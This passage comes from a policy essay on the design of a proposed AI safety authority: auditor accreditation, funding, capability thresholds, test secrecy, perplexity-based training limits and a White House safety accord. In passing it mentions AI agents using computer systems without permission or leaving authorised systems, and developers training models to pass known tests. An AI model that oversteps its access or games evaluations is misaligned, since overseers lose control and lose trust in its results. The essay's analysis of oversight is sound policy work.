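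| Who accredits auditors | A developer facing a strict auditor | The founders, or auditors that already have accreditation | An independent panel that gives written reasons and assigns auditors to developers |
| Who pays | The largest contributor | The largest contributors together | Fixed fees for several years that buy no votes |

The definition of a frontier developer could determine both who has to take the tests and who gets a vote. For example, the threshold might be a score of 70 on a set of benchmarks, with the founders' models scoring above 80 and a smaller rival's scoring 68. Lowering the threshold to 65 would make the rival pay for testing. Leaving it at 70 would spare it that cost, but might also deny it a say in rules it will have to follow next year. The charter should therefore let developers vote on the rules before their models reach the threshold.

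Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, which would give members four chances a year to reopen the argument. Members could also block an update to burden small companies. If the old threshold of 70 stays in force by default while models keep improving, more and more start-ups will cross it, although the risks they pose may be far below those of the newest models.

The test thresholds are harder to set. Suppose a test measures how often an AI agent uses computer systems without permission, and the three founders' models do so in 1%, 2% and 4% of runs. A 5% limit would let all three models pass unchanged, while a 3% limit would delay only the third. The other two founders might support 3% because they think 4% is dangerous, or because the delay would give them time to win customers. Setting the limit before anyone knows the results would make it harder to target a particular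 competitor, though each developer will have some idea of how its own model is likely to do.

Under Hassabis's proposal, the developers would help design the first tests, and the authority would later write its own and keep the questions secret. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass a particular test, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the test is fair. An expert with no ties to any developer could review the questions in confidence and publish an opinion on them.

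In November, Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki had proposed a different kind of threshold. Developers would agree not to train models beyond certain limits until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring them. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman supported the idea, but Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it would apply.

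Developers can measure perplexity without agreeing on what counts as dangerous behaviour. But a limit just beyond the best current model would hold back the leading developer while the others caught up, and one far beyond it would hold back nobody for now. The milestone could also be abused, because if it required a monitoring method that only one company had, that company could move ahead while its rivals waited. Any such agreement would also raise the antitrust problems that apply to limits on the pace of development.

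Perhaps no threshold deserves much confidence yet. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models become too capable for existing benchmarks and can change after a test. They would rather certify a developer's processes and monitor its models continuously. Monitoring should catch changes after release, but a developer can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous model, so certifying the process shouldn't replace testing the model.

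Accreditation could give developers a less visible form of control. Suppose the authority accredits six auditors and lets each developer choose one. All six will know that an auditor with a reputation for failing models may get less work. The Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen and colleagues compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Assigning auditors at random would remove much of the pressure, but a model might then go to an auditor who understands it less well than another would.

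The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on testers the companies have chosen. This is slightly overstated, because CAISI also tests some models, but most private testers need a developer's permission.

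The accreditors will also need clear rules on recusal. For example, if Barnes became a scientific adviser and METR applied for accreditation, she shouldn't take part in the decision. Christiano likewise shouldn't decide a case involving OpenAI while sitting on its foundation's board.

The authority's dependence on its founders for funding could undo all these protections. If three founders each provided $30 million of a $90 million budget, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget over a single test. FINRA faces less of this risk because a broker that stopped paying its fees could lose its right to do business. A voluntary authority would need contracts that commit its members to pay for several years.

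Nguyen and colleagues would go further and forbid AI companies from funding efforts to define what "safe" means. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, while independent institutions ran the evaluations. This would give developers less control over the content of the standards. But someone else would have to provide enough money to hire experts whom developers also want, which is why Hassabis expects industry to pay. A reasonable compromise might be for developers to pay compulsory fees into a fund that an outside trustee controls, although a private authority can't make anyone join.

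### The White House accord

The voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September works very differently, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders reportedly opposed the earlier regulator. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

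The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, each should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce how it will introduce internal controls. These controls should include monitoring for models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for these controls. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by then to review the company's compliance.

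The milestones don't call for a vote on a common standard, so no company can block one, stop another company from hiring a strict auditor, or write testing rules that the others have to follow. The disadvantage is that each company can apparently choose its own controls and auditor. If one company allows an agent to leave its authorised systems in 1% of runs and another allows 5%, both could meet the January deadline.

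The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and have acknowledged that they need standards for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The planned authority would be an obvious candidate to write common standards if it launches on time. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. In the meantime, the auditors may have to develop their own methods while working for the companies they audit, and those methods could easily become the first draft of the industry's standard.
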